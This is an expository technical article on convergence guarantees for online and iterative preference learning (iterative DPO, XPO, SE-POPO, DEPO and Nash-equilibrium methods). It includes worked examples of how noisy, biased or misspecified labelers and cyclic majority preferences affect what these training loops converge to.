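# Convergence guarantees for online and iterative preference learning, and what they say when the labeler is wrong

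## How preference learning in rounds works, and what convergence means

Online and iterative preference learning methods train language models on comparisons. The model writes answers, a labeler judges which of two is better, and an update makes answers like the winner more probable. The next comparisons use the updated model's answers. These methods belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments replace a reward function that an engineer would otherwise have to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of RLHF to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning from qualitative feedback such as pairwise preferences.

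Preference learning is now one part of the longer process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the other two parts as imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference learning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Developers repeat their training stages far more than they used to. Meta documented five RLHF steps for Llama 2, and Lambert reports that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds, though their makers publish few details.

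Theorists have proved that loops of this kind converge, but the proofs depend on assumptions about the labeler. Real labelers, human or machine, are often wrong, and sometimes their errors always go in the same direction. How useful a convergence proof is then depends on how the loop works and what converges.

### One round of training

A policy π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π0, usually a model that already follows instructions. The preference oracle judges which of two responses is better, and P(y ≻ y') is the probability that it picks y over y'. In practice, the oracle is a labeler, which can be a person, a pool of people, or another model. The ideal oracle, which nobody observes directly, represents the preferences that training should serve.

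Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, formalize the loop roughly as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each. Both may come from the current policy, or one may come from π0 or from a second policy that explores.
2. Ask the labeler which response is better, and record the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻.
3. Update the policy. One route fits a reward model, which scores single responses, to the comparisons and then trains the policy to score highly. The other route changes the policy directly on the pairs.
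4. Return to the first step with the new policy.

With human labelers, a round can take about a week. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic and Meta, which had crowdworkers evaluate each new model on roughly that schedule. For Llama 2, Meta started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept using them throughout.

### The objective and the DPO loss

Most of the theory needs a link between comparisons and some notion of quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

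P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is one point higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time, and one three points higher wins 95% of the time. To fit a reward model, we minimize −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the recorded pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response to prompt x and y⁻ is the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that because only differences in reward matter, adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

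Chasing reward alone would push the policy into territory where the reward model is unreliable. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π0).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), which is zero when the two policies agree. The KL weight β sets the price: a large β means a strong anchor. (Xiong and colleagues write η for the same quantity, and other papers use γ or τ.) The problem has an exact solution,

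π⋆(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that π0 gives the better of two responses only 10% of the time and that this response is one point ahead. With β = 10 the best policy gives it 11% of the time, with β = 1 it is 23%, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. So even the perfect solution can leave a worse response in the majority, if the anchor is strong.

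Direct preference optimization (DPO) reads this solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z terms cancel. The probability of a label then depends on the policy and the reference policy alone, so one can fit the policy to the labels just as one would fit a reward model. The loss on a pair is

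−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)) ).

Each DPO step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Iterative DPO repeats the procedure, drawing each round's pairs from the current policy.

Versions differ in whether they change the anchor between rounds. Xiong and colleagues keep π0 fixed, while other algorithms replace it each time with the policy just trained. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that with replacement, every round multiplies in another factor exp(r/β), so K perfect rounds yield a policy proportional to π0 exp(Kr/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, which in the example above raises the better response's probability from 23% to over 99.9%. With enough rounds, the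 policy puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Guarantees for fixed and moving anchors may therefore concern convergence to quite different policies.

### Offline, online and iterative training

Offline training uses comparisons collected beforehand. The original DPO recipe is offline because it samples pairs from π0 and labels them once before minimizing the loss. Online training gathers labels while the policy changes. Iterative training is its practical form, with labels arriving in large batches, though Kim and colleagues concede that such methods are strictly speaking only partly online. "On-policy" is a separate property, meaning that the responses come from the current policy.

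"Online" can describe training that collects no new preference labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the term for reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted once to a fixed dataset. The policy generates new responses as it changes, but the labeler never sees them.

Fresh comparisons help because the old ones may lack the responses that matter, a problem known as poor coverage. Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the distribution that produced the data and π is the policy of interest. Suppose the best policy would give a certain response half the time, while μ gives it once in 10,000 samples. The ratio is 5,000. A thousand pairs from μ contain 2,000 responses, so this one appears 0.2 times on average, and the labels give almost no direct information about it. If a round of training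 raises its probability to 1%, by generalizing from similar responses, the next thousand pairs contain it about twenty times. Kim and colleagues base their analysis on this effect, in which a good enough update moves the sampling policy closer to the target and makes the next batch more informative.

New labels can also repair an outdated reward model. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve adapted from earlier work. A reward model trained on π0's responses tracks true quality at first, but diverges from it as the policy moves towards responses missing from the training data. Labeling new comparisons of those responses fills the gap. Responses can be well covered and still be labeled wrongly, however, because coverage measures only whether labels exist. Kim and colleagues cite findings that repeated training on one AI labeler's signals can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

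### Regret, duality gap and two senses of convergence

If a hidden reward exists, the objective above, J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π0), gives every policy a score. A policy's shortfall is J(π⋆) − J(π), and regret is the total shortfall over all rounds. For example, a loop that falls short by 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 has a regret of 0.7. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. J uses the reward of the oracle that the theorem assumes, so if that oracle is the wrong one, low regret is little evidence that the policies do well by the right one.

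Some preferences admit no hidden reward, because they run in a circle. The target is then a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The duality gap measures the distance to it:

gap(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − min over π' of P(π ≻ π'),

where P(π ≻ π') is the rate at which responses from π win against responses from π'. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, use a three-response example that works like rock, paper, scissors: A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. A policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each loses to an opponent that always plays C, by 62.5% to 37.5%, so its gap is 0.25. An equal mix of all three has a gap of zero. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, treat a small gap as a certificate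 of approximate alignment. It certifies that rivals can barely exploit the policy under the given preferences, which is a narrower thing. They also put the KL penalty into the payoff, and the gap then refers to the penalized game.

A loop can approach an equilibrium in two senses. Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all policies so far approaches it. For example, a loop in the same game might play only A, then only C, then only B, and start over. Each policy has the worst possible gap, 1, but the average over full cycles is the equal mix, which has a gap of zero. This example is exaggerated, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* how mirror descent, a standard algorithm for such games, similarly circles the equilibrium while its average converges. To deploy that average, a developer would have to store the past models and draw on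 all of them. A developer who ships one model therefore needs last-iterate convergence, which means that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. An example is a loop that starts from "always A" and settles at playing A, B and C one third of the time each.

### Four kinds of error

Labels, preference models and fitting procedures can each introduce errors, and people often call all of them "noise". More data fixes some of these errors but not others.

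Random label noise is error unrelated to what the responses contain. In the simplest version, each label flips with probability ε. If the oracle picks y with probability p, the noisy labels pick it with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is 0.68 for p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2. Collecting more labels reduces the scatter around 0.68 but doesn't recover 0.8, though the preferred response still wins more often as long as ε is below one half. Ordinary DPO on such labels learns reward differences that are too small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a correction for a known ε, which weights the loss on the recorded pair by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss on the reversed pair, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. The correction is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the labels are coin flips and the divisor is zero.

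Estimates of the noise in real data vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, and close to 50% for the worst datasets. Part of the difference may come from what counts as an error, since a pair on which people disagree can be mistaken for a mislabeled one. The same paper argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, which a single ε cannot represent. Purely random noise does limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% random labels averaged 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of ranking answers, close to the result with clean labels. With 75% random labels they still reached 0.722, where guessing gives 0.5.

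A preference model of the wrong form fails even when every label is right. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards reproduces these preferences. Fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, and more labels do not reduce the error. A richer model that scores pairs instead of single responses helps.

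A reward model can also fit correct labels badly. It may have seen too few comparisons, or none involving the kinds of responses the policy now produces, or it may have learned a shortcut such as favoring length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Stylistic features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. More data can reduce this kind of error if it covers what the earlier data missed. To counter shortcuts, the paper added training pairs in which the response with the stylistic feature loses. It also traces part of the problem to imbalances in the training labels themselves, so its results don't come purely from fitting correct labels badly.

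Systematic bias shifts labels in the same direction each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists familiar forms, such as seeing longer answers as more helpful and preferring a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Suppose the ideal oracle would pick the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but labelers biased towards length pick it 40% of the time. A hundred labels are enough to estimate the 40% to within about ten percentage points, and ten thousand to within about one. The extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't move it towards the oracle's 60%.

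Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent errors centered on a stable preference fade as labels accumulate, whereas a persistent shift survives aggregation even if the raters work independently. If raters share the shift, measuring their agreement will not reveal it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that psychological strain on raters causes the bias. They have not yet tested this, but the statistical argument does not depend on it. New rounds of comparisons add labels from the same source, so the shift remains. In a remark before their convergence proof, Kim and colleagues explain that they assume an exact oracle because the learned preferences would otherwise converge to the oracle's.

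## Learning a hidden reward: bounds for iterative DPO and its relatives

The best reason to assume a hidden reward is that some tasks have one. A program passes a certain number of tests, and a proof is either valid or not. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) add in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that people can often recognize a good answer they couldn't have produced, because checking a proof or a program tends to be easier than writing it. A model that keeps proposing answers and learning from people's judgments could therefore come to produce better answers than its judges could.

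If a reward exists, the main question is how many comparisons it takes to find a policy close to the best one. That number need not grow with the number of possible responses, or with how rarely the starting policy produces good ones. Since 2025, there has also been a method that doesn't need vastly more comparisons when some responses are far better than others. All of these results assume that the labels are exact samples from a Bradley-Terry model.

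### From dueling bandits to language models

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only on the one it chose. A dueling bandit is a variant in which the learner chooses two options at a time and learns only which one wins. Xiong and colleagues trace the theory of RLHF to this setting, citing work by Yue and others from 2012. The oracle assumption is that each pair of options has a fixed win probability and each label is an independent draw from it.

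The typical bound on regret after T comparisons is of order √T, and a case with two options shows why. Suppose the better option wins with probability 1/2 + Δ. The learner needs about 1/Δ² comparisons to identify it, and each mistake adds Δ to the regret, so regret levels off around 1/Δ. Regret also can't exceed ΔT, the regret from choosing wrong every time. The worst case occurs when these two limits are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where regret is about √T. With 10,000 comparisons, the hardest gap is one percentage point, and total regret is about 100, or 0.01 per comparison.

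With K options the bound grows to about √(KT), which is useless for language, where a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ answers of 100 words. A theory of preference learning for language models has to assume that responses have something in common, so that a label on one pair is informative about others.

### Exploring under a KL penalty

Xiong and colleagues assume a linear reward r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ(x, y) is a vector of d known features of the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown vector with norm at most B. Their oracle assumption is that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with exactly this reward. They also assume the learner can compute the best KL-regularized policy for any reward, which DPO or reinforcement learning only approximates in practice.

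The proof starts from an identity for the shortfall of a policy π̂ that is optimal for an estimated reward r̂:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = E_π⋆[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − β KL(π⋆‖π̂).

So the estimate only has to be accurate on responses that π⋆ or π̂ would give. Labels on π̂'s responses are easy to get, but π⋆ is still unknown, so the algorithm uses a second policy to search for responses π⋆ would give. Each round goes as follows.

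1. Fit the reward to all labels collected so far, and compute the main policy, which is the best one for that reward.
2. Choose a second policy whose responses differ from the main policy's in ways that past labels say little about.
3. Draw a batch of prompts, sample one response from each policy, and have the labeler compare them.

The second step can be made precise with an uncertainty bonus proportional to √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the difference between the average features of the two policies' responses and Σ is a matrix that adds up the feature differences in all past pairs. If past pairs differed a lot in length but little in tone, Σ is large in the direction of length and small in the direction of tone, so a second policy with a different tone gets a large bonus. A constraint limits the second policy's KL divergence from the main policy to what the information gained justifies. The main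 policy, which is the one to be deployed, uses the fitted reward without the bonus.

This search can't go on for long. Every labeled pair enlarges Σ in its own direction, and in d dimensions a learner can run into large uncertainty only about d times, up to logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues conclude that with batches of d/(γ²ε²) comparisons and roughly d log d rounds, at least one of the main policies comes within ε of the optimum, with high probability. The total number of labels is about

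d²/(γ²ε²), where γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)).

Halving the permitted shortfall thus quadruples the number of labels needed. Finding the good round requires a validation set, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy is the best.

This result needs no starting dataset. A simpler variant always uses the reference policy as the second policy, but it requires starting data that already cover the difference between π⋆ and the reference. Xiong and colleagues consider this coverage realistic when the starting dataset is about as large as the set of new labels, as with Llama 2, for which Meta added 1.4 million online comparisons to its initial data.

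The bound is attractive because d describes the reward rather than the language model. Judging whether a text is polite takes far fewer features than writing polite text, so a simple reward should take little data to learn, however large the policy is. The weak point is the bonus, which has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners substitute rough methods such as comparing checkpoints from different stages of training, sampling at different temperatures, or comparing an ordinary response with the best of n.

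In the main experiments, UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, served as the labeler and also defined the true reward, so these experiments test the algorithm with a labeler that is correct by construction.

### Rare good responses

Most iterative DPO samples both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues show that this can fail badly, using an example where a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy very rarely gives the better one. Until the policy samples the better response, every pair consists of two copies of the worse one, and the labels carry no information.

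They prove that for any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, each with one comparison. The probability of this stays above a fixed constant as β shrinks. That is six rounds for β = 0.05, but 134,000 for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. Offline DPO and iterative DPO with large batches have the same problem.

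Rare responses matter when the anchor is weak. With β = 0.01, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰, so the best policy may nearly always give an answer that the reference policy gives once in 270,000 samples.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, changes the DPO procedure in two places. It draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. It then minimizes

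α Σ log π(ỹ|x) + (DPO loss on all pairs so far),

where α > 0 sets the strength of exploration. The added term lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical responses and so shifts probability to others.

This counts as optimism because giving ordinary responses a low probability implies that better ones exist. By the identity behind DPO, the best policy satisfies β log(π⋆(y|x)/π0(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the best score attainable on the prompt. Any policy therefore contains an implicit estimate of V, which is higher when the policy gives ordinary responses a lower probability. If a better response does exist, the policy finds it and keeps it; otherwise, the labeler rejects the new response and the DPO loss pulls the policy back.

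The guarantee is that after T comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found so far satisfies, up to a constant,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

It assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with total rewards between 0 and R_max. V_max bounds the magnitude of β log(π/π0) for every candidate policy π, and |Π| is the number of candidates. The constant C, called coverability, is the largest coverage ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all candidates and responses, with the sampling distribution μ chosen to make that maximum as small as possible.

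With two responses, C is at most 2, because μ can give each response probability 1/2. The corresponding ratio to the reference policy could be 270,000, and earlier bounds for sampling without deliberate exploration depend on this kind of ratio. XPO does not need to find μ or sample from it, and its bound has no factor of exp(1/β).

These savings are in labels, though, and may not extend to computation. The XPO objective is non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder to minimize as β approaches zero.

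### The exponential factor and how to remove it

XPO's bound still contains e^(2R_max), so the number of labels needed for a given shortfall grows like e^(4R_max). This is because the logistic function flattens out, so once a response beats its opponent almost every time, increasing its reward further hardly changes the labels. The table shows this effect for two candidates whose rewards differ by two points, each compared only with a common, weaker opponent.

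| Candidates' lead over the opponent | Win rates against the opponent | Comparisons per candidate before the difference reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 points | 73.1% and 95.3% | about 20 |
| 5 and 7 points | 99.3% and 99.9% | about 900 |
| 10 and 12 points | 99.995% and 99.999% | about 134,000 |

If the candidates were compared with each other instead, the better one would win 88% of the time in every row, and a few comparisons would be enough. Xiong and colleagues' bound has the same weakness, because its factor of 1/γ² grows from 26 at B = 1 to about 22,600 at B = 5.

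Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that large reward gaps are common in practice, for example when a question has a single correct answer. Xie and colleagues had left open whether any efficient algorithm could handle such gaps. SE-POPO, the algorithm Chen, Chen and colleagues propose, does so by repeatedly replacing the opponent.

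Training runs in about R_max stages. Within a stage, the second response in each pair always comes from the same policy, the sampler, which starts as the reference policy. The learner looks for a policy that beats the sampler as often as the best policy would. Its exploration bonus favors high predicted win rates, whereas earlier methods favored high predicted rewards. The policy it finds becomes the next stage's sampler. Even a poor sampler is useful, because it is easy to distinguish a policy that beats it nearly every time from one that beats it half the time. Each stage can therefore gain at least a constant amount of reward.

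After enough stages the sampler is good enough for win rates to translate back into rewards at a modest price. For a response y, an opponent y' and the best response y⋆, Chen and colleagues prove that if r(y) − r(y') ≤ 1, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [P(y⋆ ≻ y') − P(y ≻ y')].

The total number of labels is of order d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. A seventh power is still steep, but for R_max = 10 it is ten million, while e^(4R_max) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. (The constants differ, so only the growth is comparable.)

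The theorem assumes a Bradley-Terry oracle whose win probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair, though an appendix extends the result beyond the linear case. It also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, which nearly removes the anchor, so the theorem is about plain reward. The output is a policy drawn at random from all those in the last stage, so the guarantee is an average-iterate one.

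Papers disagree about which policy should supply the second response in each comparison. Xie and colleagues draw it from the reference policy, because drawing both responses from the current policy can stall exploration when β is small. Chen and colleagues reply that the current policy soon beats the reference so reliably that it learns nothing more from the labels. When they compared the two choices in ordinary iterative DPO, both models beat the starting model 87% of the time after two rounds, but their average rewards were −3.35 with two current responses and −4.09 with one from the reference. The win rates were equal despite the difference in reward, which is the flattening from the table in a real model. SE-POPO compromises by keeping its sampler fixed long enough for the analysis to work, then updating it.

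### Bonuses from past comparisons

The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO do not depend directly on which pairs the labeler has already seen. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add an uncertainty term close to Xiong and colleagues' to a DPO-style objective. Their method, DEPO, turns each response into a vector by averaging the language model's internal activations over the response, and records which directions past comparisons have covered. A pair in a poorly covered direction gets a larger bonus. The paper again assumes a Bradley-Terry labeler, with a reward that is linear in known features.

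Their theorem bounds preference regret, the total shortfall in win rate against the sampler. In the worst case it is of order

√T log(|R|/δ) + e^(O(S)) d√T,

where S limits the length of the reward's parameter vector. If the comparisons are diverse, meaning that their average coverage of every direction is at least some constant c, then √(dT/c), plus a term that does not grow with T, replaces d√T. Zhang and colleagues present this as the gain from adapting to the data. But the feature vectors have length at most one, which forces c to be no larger than 1/d, and √(dT/c) is then never smaller than d√T. The gain can only be in constants and logarithms. The exponential factor in the reward scale has also returned.

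The experimental evidence is stronger. Zhang and colleagues ran four methods for three training rounds each, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and using the same reward model as the labeler.

| Method after three rounds | Win rate on held-out prompts, judged by the training labeler | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with a different AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.5% | 36.1% |
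| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% |
| POPO (preference-based bonus) | 73.2% | 40.1% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% |

The starting model scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2, so plain iterative DPO accounts for most of the improvement, and exploration adds two to five points. The exponential lower bound for passive sampling is for the worst case, and three rounds on ordinary chat prompts seem far from it. Chen and colleagues also found that their method and XPO produced somewhat longer answers than DPO, and they suspect that the exploration term encourages length.

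Zhang and colleagues also tried programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the preferred program is the one that passes more tests. On problems of medium difficulty, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 14.5% with iterative DPO and to 18.8% with DEPO. The number of tests passed is about as close to a hidden reward as preference learning gets, but this setting fits the theory badly because the program that passes more tests always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward, so R_max is also infinite and neither the exponential nor the polynomial bounds give any guarantee.

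### What an exact step of iterative DPO achieves

The guarantees so far are stated in terms of the number of labels. Other work analyzes the updates when each one is exact, as if the labeler had compared every pair of responses an unlimited number of times. It covers loops with a moving anchor, whose target is the policy that maximizes reward alone, written π^max here to distinguish it from π⋆.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, argue that each step brings the policy closer to the optimum implied by the oracle, which they assume to be Bradley-Terry. In terms of π^max the inequality is

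KL(π^max‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π^max‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k).

The proof is short. An exact step gives π_{k+1} = π_k exp(r/β)/Z_k. Inserting this into the left-hand side gives

KL(π^max‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π^max‖π_k) − E_π^max[r]/β + log Z_k.

The same formula for π_{k+1} also gives log Z_k = E_{π_{k+1}}[r]/β − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k). Substituting this leaves the two KL terms of the inequality, minus (E_π^max[r] − E_{π_{k+1}}[r])/β. The subtracted term can't be negative, because no policy has higher expected reward than π^max, so dropping it proves the claim.

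Li and colleagues define the optimum as the policy proportional to exp(r), but that policy does not maximize reward, and the last step of the proof fails when it is the target. For example, suppose two responses differ in reward by one point, β = 1, and the starting policy gives each response half the time. One exact step reaches the policy proportional to exp(r), which gives the better response 73% of the time. The next step raises this to 88%, and the distance to Li and colleagues' target rises from zero to 0.08. With π^max as the target, the inequality holds at every step.

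The result that Li and colleagues call a contraction has no fixed factor by which the distance shrinks. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) gives a convergence rate by treating iterative DPO as a proximal point method, a standard optimization scheme in which each step improves the objective but is penalized for moving away from the previous point. After T rounds with N comparisons each, the expected reward falls short of the maximum by an optimization error of about β/T plus a statistical error that shrinks as N grows but increases with the number of rounds and with 1/β. The analysis again assumes that the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model.

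If the best response leads all others by a clear margin, the policy approaches it exponentially fast. In the earlier example, where the better response starts at 10% and is one point ahead, exact steps at β = 1 raise its share to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%.

He and colleagues also add momentum, which pushes each update a little further in the direction of the last one. Momentum of strength α multiplies the optimization error by 1 − α and the statistical error by 1/(1 − α). In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, momentum raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 31.73%, 1.78 points above iterative DPO.

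These results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' proof that iterative DPO can get stuck, because exact steps can converge even when sample-based steps fail at any realistic number of labels. An exact step multiplies the odds of a rare good response by exp(1/β) for each point of advantage, no matter how rare the response is, but a sample-based step can't do so until the response has been sampled. In He and colleagues' theorem, this difficulty appears in the statistical error, which contains coverage ratios with the square of π_t(y|x) in the denominator. If the current policy gives a response once in 1,000 samples and the relevant later policies give it half the time, the ratio is 250,000.

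### Faster rates from the KL penalty

Bounds of order √T are loose when the anchor is strong. This follows from another exact identity for the shortfall, J(π⋆) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π⋆). If the policy comes from a reward estimate with a small error e, the divergence is about Var(e)/(2β²), where the variance is over responses. The shortfall is then about Var(e)/(2β), so it scales with the square of the error.

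In the same example, with the anchor fixed and β = 1, overestimating the one-point lead by 0.2 results in a loss of 0.0038. Overestimating it by 0.1 results in a loss of 0.0009, about a quarter as much.

Squared estimation errors typically fall like 1/t after t well-chosen comparisons. The shortfall in round t is then also of order 1/t, and the regret over T rounds grows like log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten but log T by only 1.5. Xie and colleagues also expected tighter bounds to be possible for large β. This argument isn't a complete proof, because it assumes that the comparisons cover the responses that matter. It also becomes weaker as β shrinks, since the shortfall contains 1/β and the approximation holds only for errors that are small compared with β. The argument still requires the same oracle assumption.

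### When the class lacks the true reward

All the theorems for language models also assume realizability, meaning that the right answer is among the candidates the learner considers. For XPO, the policy class must contain π⋆. Since DPO treats every policy as an implicit reward model, this is equivalent to requiring that the class can express the reward. Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in their features, and Chen and colleagues assume that their reward class contains the true reward. He and colleagues make the stronger assumption that an exact step from any policy in the class produces another policy in the class. Li and colleagues concede that such assumptions may fail for real language models.

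Even with perfect labels, the learner can then favor the wrong answer. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards 0, 2 and 1. The learner sees only the length, coded as 0, 1 and 2, and fits a reward proportional to it. No slope ranks the medium answer first, although it is the best. Comparisons of the short and medium answers suggest a slope of +2, which ranks the long answer first, while comparisons of the medium and long answers suggest −1, which ranks the short answer first.

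The learner's conclusion now depends on which pairs it samples, and in an iterative loop the policy determines those pairs. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, the anchor stays fixed with β = 1, and every round refits the slope to unlimited exact labels on pairs from the current policy. A policy that favors long answers mostly produces comparisons between the medium and the long one, which lower the slope, while a policy that favors short answers produces comparisons that raise it. The loop converges to a slope of about 0.29, where the policy gives the long answer 43% of the time and the medium one 32%. The best policy would give the medium answer 67% of the time and the long one 24%.

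A richer reward model fixes the problem in this case. Adding the square of the length as a second feature would let the learner express the true reward exactly. When preferences form a cycle, no reward built from features of single responses can represent them, so the learner needs a different goal.

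## Aiming for an equilibrium when no reward exists

The usual replacement for the highest-scoring policy is one that no rival beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists for any set of preferences, even cyclic ones, and a family of algorithms can provably find or approximate it. However, some of their guarantees cover only the average of all policies produced during training, and many are for reaching the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, which a rival can still beat more than half the time.

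### How a majority can go in circles

Suppose users ask an assistant how to spend a Sunday, and it can suggest going outdoors (A), reading (B) or watching television (C). *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to illustrate cyclic preferences. Say the users form three groups with these rankings.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
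| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

The groups with 40% and 25% of users prefer A to B, for a total of 65%. Similarly, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Every user has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did with the three equal groups earlier.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each of the three pairs gives the highest reward to the response with the best average win rate. Here B wins 55% on average, A 52.5% and C 42.5%. A policy that maximizes this reward always picks B and suggests reading, although 65% of users would prefer a suggestion to go outdoors.

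To find the equilibrium, take each response's lead over the others, meaning its win rate minus its loss rate. A leads B by 0.3, B leads C by 0.5, and C leads A by 0.2. Against a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the leads are

A: 0.3b − 0.2c,  B: 0.5c − 0.3a,  C: 0.2a − 0.5b.

All of them are zero at a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. Every response, and therefore every mixture of responses, then wins exactly half of its comparisons with the policy, so this policy is the equilibrium. It produces B, the reward model's favorite, least often.

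Reward maximization also reacts abruptly to small changes in the population. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) analyzes three groups of nearly equal size with cyclic preferences. If one group grows from slightly smaller than the others to slightly larger, the reward-maximizing policy switches from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem when users split evenly between two answers, because a tiny estimation error determines which half gets its preferred answer. An equilibrium doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since with an exact tie every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always favors the same half.

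Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, a policy with a lower average reward can win more comparisons. Suppose one policy's answers are always worth 0 points, while another's are worth 1 point 70% of the time and −10 points otherwise. The second policy averages −2.3 points but wins 51% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues treat such cases as an argument against maximizing reward. A developer who worries about rare, terrible answers might draw the opposite conclusion, since win rates don't measure how badly a policy loses.

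One objection is that the cycle in the example comes from averaging over users, and that three ordinary rewards would be enough if the model knew each user's group. That would require labels that record who gave them. It would also require each person's own preferences to be consistent, an assumption psychologists have disputed since at least the 1960s.

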